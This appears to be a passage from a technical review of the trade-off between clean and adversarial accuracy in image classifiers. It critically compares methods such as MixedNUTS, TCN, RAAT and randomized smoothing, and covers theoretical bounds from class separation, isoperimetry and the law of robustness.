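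On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the best unmixed robust model of the time and 0.87 points less robust accuracy. This trade-off is far better than any in the TRADES sweep above. It is possible because even the leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench withstands attacks on fewer than half of the images. On the rest, it is already wrong or can be attacked successfully, so using the normal network's prediction there would not reduce robust accuracy. However, these images are hard to recognise, and confidence identifies them only imperfectly.

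Clean accuracy rises by 7.86 points while robust accuracy falls by 0.87, so boundary error, the gap between the two, rises by 8.73 points. An attack can therefore change the additional correct answers, which help a user who expects no attacks but not one who needs every correct answer to be secure.

The mixture also has an advantage in this comparison because it runs two networks, and the normal one may have had more training data. On ImageNet, Bai and colleagues use a normal network that benefits from the larger ImageNet-21k collection. The result therefore shows that a system can be more accurate on clean images at almost the same robustness, but it does not show that adversarial training could produce one network of the same size with both accuracies.

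### Training over a range of radii

Hou and Liu train one network for several radii by giving it the radius ε as an additional input. Their threat-conditional network (TCN) converts ε into sine and cosine values, from which a small subnetwork computes a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's features. During training, they draw a radius at random for each perturbation, choosing zero more often than the others. These additions increase the number of weights in a ResNet-18 by 4.6%.

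In the paper's main CIFAR-10 result, TCN reaches 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 84.07% and 43.10% for plain adversarial training at 8/255. But TCN takes the attack's strength as an input, which was set to zero for the clean images and 8/255 for the attacked ones. Anyone who knew which images an attacker had changed could send the others to a normal network, which has 95.09% clean accuracy. Hou and Liu acknowledge that TCN needs this input and leave the case of unknown strength to future work.

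With the input perturbation fixed at 8/255, TCN has 87.44% clean accuracy. Under PGD, it still appears to shift the trade-off curve, by 3.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.1 points of robust accuracy. The result reverses under AutoAttack, where TCN's robust accuracy at 8/255 falls to 25.28%, compared with 31.29% for adversarial training. The plain network trained at 4/255 beats TCN on both measures, with 88.51% clean and 26.78% robust accuracy. On a WideResNet-28-10, TCN's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 24.47%, 13 points below that of adversarial training at 8/255.

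The paper nevertheless claims that TCN matches or surpasses the best baseline at every radius under every attack. Under AutoAttack, this is true only at 1/255, and TCN falls short of the best baseline on clean images. TCN's accuracy is almost 20 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with 12 points for the plain network, which suggests that PGD often fails to find successful perturbations for TCN.

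### Images close to the boundary

Other methods treat some training images differently from the rest. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured how much an attack changes a network's scores. In a normally trained ResNet-18, the scores change more for images that the network misclassifies under attack than for those it still classifies correctly. After adversarial training, the scores change less for the misclassified images than for the others. Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training makes the scores too consistent on the misclassified images, and that this leaves the decision boundary in a worse position.

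The measurement is compatible with Wang and Liu's explanation but is weak evidence for it, because it also has a simpler reading. An image close to the boundary needs only a small change in its scores to be misclassified, and the failures include images that the network gets wrong before any attack.

The training method RPAT penalizes the network when its scores don't change in proportion to the perturbation. For example, a third of the way from the clean image to the perturbed one, the scores should have made a third of their total change.

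*Robust Alignment*, whose author team overlaps with Wang and Liu's, offers more direct evidence about images near the boundary. Wang and colleagues picked out the training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack of only 0.8/255. Reducing the perturbations for these images to that level, or to zero, barely affected robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations for the remaining images made the network much less robust. Some of the clean accuracy loss from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 therefore seems unnecessary for robustness.

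The resulting method, RAAT, uses smaller perturbations for the images near the boundary and adds a consistency term. The program makes two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping it differently, attacks both and blends the results. The network's output for the blend should match the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked versions. Averaged over three runs, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the results are:

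| Dataset and network | Adversarial training: clean / robust | RAAT: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 59.89% / 27.81% |

RAAT appears to shift the curve only slightly. Cons-AT, an older consistency method, reaches 83.42% clean and 47.72% robust accuracy in the first of these settings, and it differs from RAAT by no more than the variation between runs. RPAT's gain is even smaller. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, RPAT reaches 82.27% clean and 50.75% robust accuracy, while ReBAT, an earlier method, reaches 82.09% and 50.72%. A version of RAAT built on ReBAT's code reaches 82.76% and 51.65%.

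A normally trained ResNet-18 has about 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so RAAT recovers less than one point of the roughly twelve-point gap. Robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy by several times as much, but it used additional images.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a certification method, so it gives a guarantee instead of a result under a particular attack. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and predicts the most frequent class. If this class has probability p greater than one half under the noise, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

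σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The worst case is a network whose boundary is a flat plane at exactly this distance from the image. Moving the image onto the plane would make the two sides equally likely. Any other boundary with the same p tolerates at least as large a move.

With p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius grows from 0.58 at σ = 0.25 to 2.33 at σ = 1. But more noise also hides detail that the network needs, so p falls and some predictions become wrong. The program also has to estimate p from a sample. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

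Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this guarantee and measured the balance on ImageNet. The certified accuracy at a radius is the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a guarantee of at least that radius:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
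| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% |

Changing σ trades one accuracy against the other, but a network that handles noise better improves the trade-off. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise from each image before passing it to a much larger classifier. They reached 71% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which isn't comparable with the ℓ∞ results above.

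### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of two methods requires the same training data, network, perturbation radius and attack, and each baseline must be trained well. Both *Robust Alignment* and the paper by Hou and Liu report results for plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tested with AutoAttack at the same radius. Clean accuracy is similar, at 82.92% and 84.07%, but robust accuracy is 46.74% in *Robust Alignment* and 31.29% in Hou and Liu's paper. This 15-point difference is many times larger than RAAT's improvement. Robust overfitting is a likely cause, because Hou and Liu train for 200 epochs and describe no early stopping, while *Robust Alignment* uses the best checkpoint.

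The balance also depends on the baseline's settings, including its loss. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained only about 5% of the weights of a pretrained transformer. On CIFAR-10 this gave 82.55% clean and 41.61% robust accuracy, against 85.04% and 41.16% when training all the weights. They acknowledge that the trade-off remains. Replacing the adversarial loss with TRADES changed the balance more than restricting the weights did, giving 87.00% clean and 41.04% robust accuracy. A comparison at a single setting can therefore make a better choice of loss look like a better method.

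Combining the two accuracies into one number hides such differences and requires deciding how much weight each gets. *Robust Alignment* uses both the ordinary mean and the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure. On CIFAR-10, one older method has 84.06% clean and 49.82% robust accuracy, against 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT. The older method ranks above ReBAT by the ordinary mean but below it by the harmonic mean. Plotting each method's whole trade-off curve avoids having to choose a weighting.

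Mixed classifiers should be tested with attacks designed for the complete system. The all-or-nothing output in MixedNUTS has no useful gradient, so a standard gradient attack could fail even where a successful perturbation exists. Bai and colleagues therefore strengthened AutoAttack and designed their attacks to get around this output. An attack on only one of the two networks would be too weak, because the same perturbation has to make the normal network misclassify the input and reduce the robust network's confidence.

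## Image classes that are far apart

A better training method can close the clean-accuracy gap only if some classifier is both accurate and robust on the data. Yang and colleagues argue that such a classifier exists for ordinary image datasets, because images of different classes differ by much more than the perturbations used in experiments. If they are right, the trade-off comes from how people train networks, not from the images.

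### Distances between images of different classes

If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around them overlap. A classifier can give an input in the overlap only one label, so an attacker can make it wrong about at least one of the two images. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class, and from each test image to the nearest training image of another class. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class dataset drawn from ImageNet. The last column divides the smallest training distance by the 2ε that robustness requires:

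| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training image | Training distance ÷ 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

In CIFAR-10, even the two closest training images of different classes differ by 54 of the 255 steps in at least one colour value. The balls around them do not overlap until their radius reaches about 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255.

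The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. One SVHN picture occurs twice in the training set, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and another is clearly mislabelled. Yang and colleagues removed these three of the 73,257 examples. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures occur twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two more are very noisy. No classifier can classify both copies of such a picture correctly, even without an attacker, but these duplicates are far too few to explain a gap of several percentage points.

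### A classifier built from distances

Suppose any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. Let dᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input of class i. The classifier predicts the class with the smallest dᵢ(x).

When a perturbation moves an input x of class y by less than r, to x′, the distance d_y(x′) is less than r because x itself belongs to class y. Every input of another class j is at least 2r from x and therefore more than r from x′, so d_j(x′) is greater than r. The nearest class is still y. The classifier therefore has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy at every radius below r. At exactly r, another class can tie with y but can't be nearer.

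Yang and colleagues use dᵢ(x)/r as the scores and predict the class with the lowest score. Moving x by some distance changes each dᵢ by at most that distance, so the local Lipschitz constant L is at most 1/r. At an unperturbed input, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. The safe radius, which is the margin divided by 2L, is therefore at least 2 ÷ (2/r) = r. A classifier's scores can thus change little around the data and still classify all of it correctly, as long as the classes are far enough apart for the prediction to change between them.

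The classifier in the theorem resembles the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the label of the closest training image. But the theorem's classifier uses the distance to every image that could belong to a class, and no one has a complete list of those images.

To check that ordinary networks can represent a robust classifier for these datasets, Yang and colleagues trained some on the test images as well as the training images. On CIFAR-10 the network reached 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy, and the results on MNIST and SVHN were almost as high. Because the training data included the test images, these results show that standard architectures are large enough to fit the balls around these particular images, but not that they could do so for all the images a camera might produce. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) object in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*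 that a network may have to be enormous to approximate the distance-based classifier everywhere.

### The reply to the weak-feature model

Yang and colleagues make two objections to the distribution on which Tsipras and colleagues proved that high clean accuracy rules out robustness. Its classes aren't separated, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features, being Gaussian, can take any value in either class. The proof also requires ε to be at least twice the mean of each weak feature, whereas in image datasets ε is much smaller than r.

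As the first objection shows, the two sides disagree about whether the robust features of photographs completely determine the label. If the strong feature is always correct, the conflict between robustness and accuracy disappears.

The second objection compares two different quantities. The mean of a weak feature is the strength of one small signal, while r is half the distance between the closest images of different classes. In the ℓ∞ norm, a single colour value can determine that distance. A dataset can have a large r and still contain useful features that a perturbation of size ε reverses. Separation only means that a classifier with complete knowledge of the classes would not need those features.

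### Slope and generalisation in trained networks

If a robust and accurate classifier exists, something must prevent training from producing it. Yang and colleagues examined how steep trained networks are and how well they generalise. They trained a WideResNet-40-10 on CIFAR-10 with several methods and attacked each resulting network with ten steps of PGD at a radius of 0.031. To estimate the local Lipschitz constant, they searched the ball around each test image for the point where the scores changed most per unit of distance, then averaged these maximum rates over the images. Gradient regularisation, in the second row, penalises the slope of the loss.

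| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lipschitz constant | Clean generalisation gap | Robust generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.7 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.5 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| Adversarial | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.2 | 16.3 | 49.9 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.0 | 14.8 | 44.6 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 22.4 | 14.2 | 47.7 |
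| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.1 | 14.5 | 42.7 |

Adversarial training and TRADES make the network's slope at least fifteen times lower than normal training does. Gradient regularisation produces almost the same slope as TRADES with β = 1, but less than half the robust accuracy. A low slope isn't enough for robustness, because the distance to the decision boundary also depends on the margin.

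Raising β from 1 to 3 improves both clean and robust accuracy, and robust accuracy also rises under a stronger attack that tries each wrong class in turn. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep on a smaller network, every increase in β lowered clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained each network only once, so the 0.6-point rise in clean accuracy could be due to chance. From β = 1 to β = 6, though, robust accuracy rises by 4.9 points while clean accuracy falls by only 0.5, a far smaller loss than in Zhang and colleagues' sweep.

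Yang and colleagues conclude from the last two columns that robust training generalises poorly. However, the clean generalisation gap adds little information beyond the clean test accuracy. All these networks except the one with gradient regularisation classify about 99% or more of the clean training images correctly, so the gap is roughly 100 minus the test accuracy. The robust gap is more informative. The adversarially trained network classifies 93% of the training images correctly under attack, but only 44% of the test images. The network is therefore large enough to fit the balls it was trained on, but fails on new images. A poor training method could cause this, but so could a shortage of training images.

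The distance between classes also does not predict how much clean accuracy a network loses. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 10.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.2 on SVHN, although SVHN's classes are closer together relative to ε. The loss is 3.1 points on Restricted ImageNet, where the classes are 18 times as far apart as robustness requires. It nearly disappears only on MNIST, where normal networks already exceed 99% accuracy.

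### Dropout

Dropout, a standard way to improve generalisation, switches off a random share of the network's internal units at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Rice and colleagues did not include it among their remedies for robust overfitting. Yang and colleagues added it to robust training at a rate of 0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. The third row is robust self-training without unlabelled images, where the training loss is the clean loss plus twice the adversarial loss.

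| Training | SVHN | SVHN with dropout | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.85% / 2.66% | 96.66% / 1.52% | 93.81% / 0% | 93.87% / 0% |
| Adversarial | 91.68% / 54.17% | 93.05% / 57.90% | 83.51% / 43.51% | 85.20% / 43.07% |
| Clean plus adversarial loss | 92.39% / 51.39% | 95.19% / 55.22% | 83.87% / 41.75% | 85.49% / 40.24% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 91.85% / 54.37% | 94.10% / 62.41% | 85.55% / 46.63% | 86.43% / 49.01% |
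| TRADES, β = 6 | 91.83% / 58.12% | 93.46% / 63.24% | 84.46% / 48.58% | 84.69% / 52.32% |

On SVHN, dropout raises clean and robust accuracy for every robust method. With dropout, the combined loss trails the normal network in clean accuracy by 1.5 points instead of 3.5, even though the normal network also has dropout. This is good evidence that the training method caused more than half of that gap. On CIFAR-10, dropout shrinks the gap for TRADES with β = 3 only from 8.3 to 7.4 points.

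In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, dropout raises the Lipschitz constant from 26 to 32 for adversarial training and from 24 to 34 for the combined loss. These are also the two methods whose robust accuracy falls. The increases contradict the paper's statement that dropout lowers the constant for all methods.

### From a sample to the distribution

The theorem requires a minimum distance between all possible inputs of different classes, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that any closer pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. They also describe the benchmarks as quite clean, with few dogs that look like cats, so the argument may not apply to images that nobody has selected.

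Another of their experiments shows that separation in a sample can imply little about accuracy on new images. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still twice the required 0.062. The average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. By the theorem, some classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and robust on this training set, but no classifier can predict the random label of a new image more than one time in ten. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference among 3,072 colour values, so almost any two photographs are far apart, whatever they show.

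Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extend the calculation to radii at which balls overlap. When the balls around examples of different classes all share a point, a classifier's chances of being right about those examples under attack can add up to at most 1. A linear program uses these limits to find the lowest possible robust error. For three equally common examples, it is 1/2 if each pair of balls overlaps but no point lies in all three, and 2/3 if such a point exists. Robustly trained networks make far more errors than the computed minimum, and the difference is much larger with many classes than with two. The result supports Yang and colleagues, but the calculation also treats a finite dataset as if it were the whole distribution.

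Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that the classes in the real distribution are not separated. In CIFAR-10H, which they cite as evidence, people relabelled CIFAR-10 images and disagreed on the class of more than a third of them. If an image can belong to either of two classes, the distance between those classes is zero. Zhang and Sun estimate that no classifier can have more than 67.49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

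That ceiling is almost certainly too low. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench withstands AutoAttack on 73.71% of the test images at 8/255, which is four times the radius used for the ceiling. Both figures could be right only if AutoAttack missed successful perturbations for many images. Zhang and Sun also put the lowest possible clean error at 3.1% or more, while the best normally trained model has an error of 0.5%. The problem probably comes from kernel density estimation, which approximates the distribution of images by placing a smooth bump on each example. This is very unreliable in 3,072 dimensions, and the bumps of two classes can overlap where their images don't. Still, people disagree about some labels, which is a reason to doubt that the classes are perfectly separated.

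Separation is also measured only between images in a dataset. The ball around a photograph contains a vast number of other images, and a person might put some of them in another class. On MNIST, the theorem gives a classifier that tolerates changes of up to 0.37 in every pixel, enough to erase faint strokes of a digit. If such a change turned one digit into another, the distance-based classifier would keep the old label and be over-robust.

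### A robust classifier that no one can learn

Even when the classes really are far apart, a training set may not contain enough information to find the robust classifier. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove this in what they call the No Free Robustness theorem. For any number of training examples n, they construct a family of two-class problems with these properties:

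- Every problem in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- A linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy is easy to learn.
- Every learning algorithm has less than 51% robust accuracy on average over the family, so it does hardly better than guessing.

Each input has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 features. All but the last are strong features, each set to +1 or −1 at random. A function φ assigns a label to each pattern of strong features, and the last feature is this label multiplied by a tiny number δ. The family contains one problem for each possible φ.

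The linear classifier predicts the label from the sign of the last feature, which is always correct. Someone who knows φ can also round the strong features to +1 or −1 and look up the label, and no perturbation smaller than 1 can make this classifier wrong. An attacker with a budget of δ can set the last feature to zero, so the learner has to get the label from the strong features. But since φ is arbitrary, the labels of the patterns in the training set don't help it predict the labels of other patterns.

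If n is 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, then d is 23, and the 22 strong features form 4,194,304 patterns. The training set contains at most 1.2% of them. The learner can correctly classify these and about half of the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

Inputs of different classes always differ by 2 in at least one strong feature, so the theorem of Yang and colleagues applies with r = 1, however small δ is. Separation by many times the perturbation radius therefore doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned. The construction also greatly lowers clean accuracy, unlike the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which a few more examples give one rule both good clean accuracy and good robust accuracy. Training that makes the classifier ignore the last feature lowers clean accuracy from 100% to about 50%, and restoring it requires an amount of data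 that grows exponentially with d.

For linear rules, extra separation does help. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) shows that if a linear rule separates the classes by only the distance that robustness requires, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of features. If the rule separates them by more than that, this dependence disappears. The hypercube problems have plenty of extra distance, but their robust rule is an arbitrary table of labels, so this result does not apply to them.

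Similar photographs usually show similar things, so their labels are not arbitrary. Prach and Lampert also prove that, if a robust classifier exists, the nearest-neighbour rule becomes robust with enough examples. They estimate that this would take at least 10³¹ images for CIFAR-10, based on how quickly the distance to the nearest image falls as the dataset grows. The estimate applies only to the nearest-neighbour rule, and networks generalise from far fewer images.

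### Small but useful signals in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert then looked in real images for small but predictive features, like the last one in their construction. Most of their robust networks are 1-Lipschitz, which means that the scores never change by more than the input does in Euclidean distance. The gap between the top two scores therefore guarantees a radius within which no perturbation can change the prediction. They report certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. With computation held constant, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 points, while more computation on the same images helped much less.

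They split the images into principal components, 3,072 perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained networks on some of the directions only:

| Directions kept | Share of the variance | Normal network: clean accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
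| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Directions 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, yet a normal network trained on them alone reaches 85% clean accuracy. A small perturbation can wipe out these signals, so a robust network can't use them. The third row comes closest to the hypercube. Networks generalise poorly from its large features but well from its small ones, and only the normal network does well on it.

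These small signals mostly repeat information in the larger ones. Leaving them out lowers the normal network's clean accuracy only from 94% to 91%. Robust training lowers it much more. Prach and Lampert trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture with different values of a single loss parameter. One value gave 93.2% clean and 0% certified accuracy, another gave 76.8% and 61.7%, and no value in between did well on both. Some of the first 512 directions may be fragile too, which would explain part of the 16-point difference. The rest would then arise because robust features are hard to learn from 50,000 images. The same networks can fit the training set almost perfectly with certified robustness, so they are large enough for the images they were trained on.

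## High-dimensional geometry and the size of the network

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, where distances and volumes behave differently than in two or three. Some theorems use this to show that a typical input must lie close to one the network misclassifies. Others show that a network needs very many weights to fit its training data without small changes in the input causing large changes in the output.

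### Rare mistakes close to most inputs

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Half of the inputs lie on the inner sphere, of radius 1, and half on the outer sphere, of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers then attacked it with a version of PGD that stays on the sphere, so the correct label can't change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found a mistake at an average distance of only 0.18, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

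Each coordinate of a random point on a unit sphere in n dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. Whichever point one picks as the pole, nearly the whole surface therefore lies close to the equator. A cap around the pole that holds 1% of the surface has to reach down to a height of 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.10, which leaves it about 0.10 from a typical point. Gilmer and colleagues use an older geometric theorem that a cap is the shape that keeps a given share of mistakes farthest from the average point. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest mistake is thus at most about

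Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

For an error rate of one in ten million, the limit is 5.2 / 22.4 = 0.23, not much more than the 0.18 that the attack found. Sixty networks with three architectures also came close to the limit for their error rates.

The limit disappears when μ is zero, which a network can achieve on this dataset. One architecture's decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which classifies every point correctly if all 500 of its semi-axes are between 1 and 1.3 long. With unlimited training data, all 500 were within that range. With a million examples, 325 were outside it, yet the network still made no mistakes on 20 million random points. A random point has a small component along every axis, so the faults cancel out, while an attacker can move along a single faulty axis. More data removes the vulnerability on this dataset. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a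 different learning method needs only a modest amount of data.

### A floor on robust error

The same reasoning gives exact numbers if the inputs are Gaussian, with independent features of standard deviation 1. Let the classifier's mistakes fill a region with probability μ. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that the share of inputs within Euclidean distance r of that region is at least

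Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + r )

Of all shapes with the same probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat plane) is close to the fewest inputs, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains.

A clean error of 1% gives Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, so at r = 3 the robust error is at least Φ(−2.33 + 3) = Φ(0.67), or about 75%. Whether a radius of 3 is small depends on the number of dimensions, which doesn't appear in the formula. In one dimension, a typical input has a size of about 1, so a change of 3 is about three times its size. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical input has norm √3072, or about 55, so the same change is about 5% of its length.

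| Clean error | Lowest possible robust error at radius 3 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 91% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 46% |
| 0.01% | 24% |
| 0.0001% | 4% |

The table shows a lower bound on vulnerability, not a trade-off, because the bound falls as clean error falls. Concentration of measure, the crowding of probability around any sizeable region, may explain why accurate networks are fragile, but it can't explain why robust networks make more clean errors than normal ones.

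The inequality also relies on a slightly different definition of robust error. It counts an input as an error if the model misclassifies some point in the input's ball, judged by that point's own correct label, whereas the usual definition compares the prediction with the original input's correct label. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) note that the two definitions agree whenever perturbations leave the correct label unchanged. They use the difference between the definitions to explain why the floor doesn't contradict the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved.

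### Bounds that apply even to perfect classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, ask how far an image is from the nearest image with a different prediction, whether or not either prediction is right. They assume that a generator turns d independent Gaussian numbers into an image, and that changing these numbers by some distance changes the image by at most L times as much. If the classifier assigns no class to more than half of the images, the share of images whose prediction changes within a distance η is at least

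1 − √(π/2) · exp( −η² / 2L² )

At η = 2L, this is 83%. Images scaled to match the length of the generator's input typically have a norm of about √d, so a change of size 2L is relatively small if d is large and L isn't.

The bound applies whether or not the classifier makes mistakes, so it also covers one that is always right. In that case, the perturbed image belongs to another class, and a person would relabel it too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision withstands all small perturbations, a smooth generator with a high-dimensional input can't be a correct model of natural images.

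Unlike the floor in the Gaussian example, this bound can produce a trade-off, the same one as in Zhang and colleagues' alternating intervals. A classifier can avoid the bound by predicting the same class for every image, but an accurate classifier has to divide the images among the classes, so the bound applies to it.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a similar result without a generator, for images whose values run from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere, which is 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images. For any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images, the share of its members that are misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of another prediction is at least

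1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. But at that radius the formula guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 3,400, and photographs fill so little of the space of possible images that their U is extremely large, perhaps infinite. The formula is the same for the ℓ∞ norm, where it guarantees nothing at the usual radius of 8/255 even if U is 1.

Shafahi and colleagues also show that high dimension alone doesn't make images vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. The perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier and the norm of the image both grow by a factor of b, so the limit on robustness relative to the norm is unchanged. They also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST enlarged to 3,136 pixels, so that the two datasets had almost the same dimension. CIFAR-10 was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial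 training, which they attribute to its more varied classes.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a later result that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class is concentrated in a small enough part of the space. Classes as far apart as those Yang and colleagues measured would meet that condition.

### How concentrated real images are

Whether these bounds matter for photographs depends on how quickly a region of mistakes grows when we add every point within ε of it. Mahloujifar and colleagues searched image datasets for a region that contains a given share of the images and grows as little as possible. For ℓ∞ perturbations, they covered the dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside them as mistakes.

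On CIFAR-10, they found a region that holds 5.94% of the test images and grows to 18.13% at a radius of 8/255. To compare with the network of Mądry and colleagues, they also looked for a region with a similar clean error:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Adversarially trained network: clean / robust error | Region found: clean / robust error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.20% / 10.70% | 1.35% / 8.28% |
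| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.70% / 52.96% | 14.22% / 29.21% |

On MNIST, the network's robust error is already close to the region's. On CIFAR-10, concentration can account for at most 29 of the 53 percentage points of robust error, and probably for far fewer, because a better search could find a region that grows less. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found such a region by searching among half-spaces. For regions with a clean error of about 5%, they reduced the lowest known robust error at 8/255 from about 18% to less than 7%.

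The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 6.3% clean error and 26.3% robust error. A half-space with the same clean error would presumably grow by only a few percentage points under the perturbations, so concentration explains little of the 20-point difference. However, nobody has trained a classifier whose errors fill such a half-space. The search for these half-spaces also ignores class labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that labels are essential for estimating the lowest achievable robust error, which may therefore be higher than the half-spaces suggest.

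The generator bound is equally loose. Fawzi and colleagues calculate that, for a quarter of CIFAR-10 images, a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's norm must be able to change the prediction. For an adversarially trained WideResNet, the measured figure was 0.2%, a fiftieth of the bound.

Isoperimetry also applies to networks before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional ReLU networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers have adversarial examples, however wide they are. Vulnerability can therefore arise without training data, but the proof doesn't limit how robust training can make a network.

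### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, use the same geometry to connect robustness to the number of weights. Suppose a training set has n inputs with d features each, scaled so that a typical input has norm 1, and labels between −1 and 1. Part of each label is noise with average variance σ², which no function of the input can predict. Consider all the functions that a network with p weights can compute. With high probability over the training set, every one of them whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − τ has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

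(τ / σ) · √( nd / p )

Slope here means the network's steepest slope anywhere, measured in the ℓ2 norm. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. A network with about n weights can fit the labels, but its slope is of order √d. Reducing the slope to order 1 takes about nd weights, d times as many.

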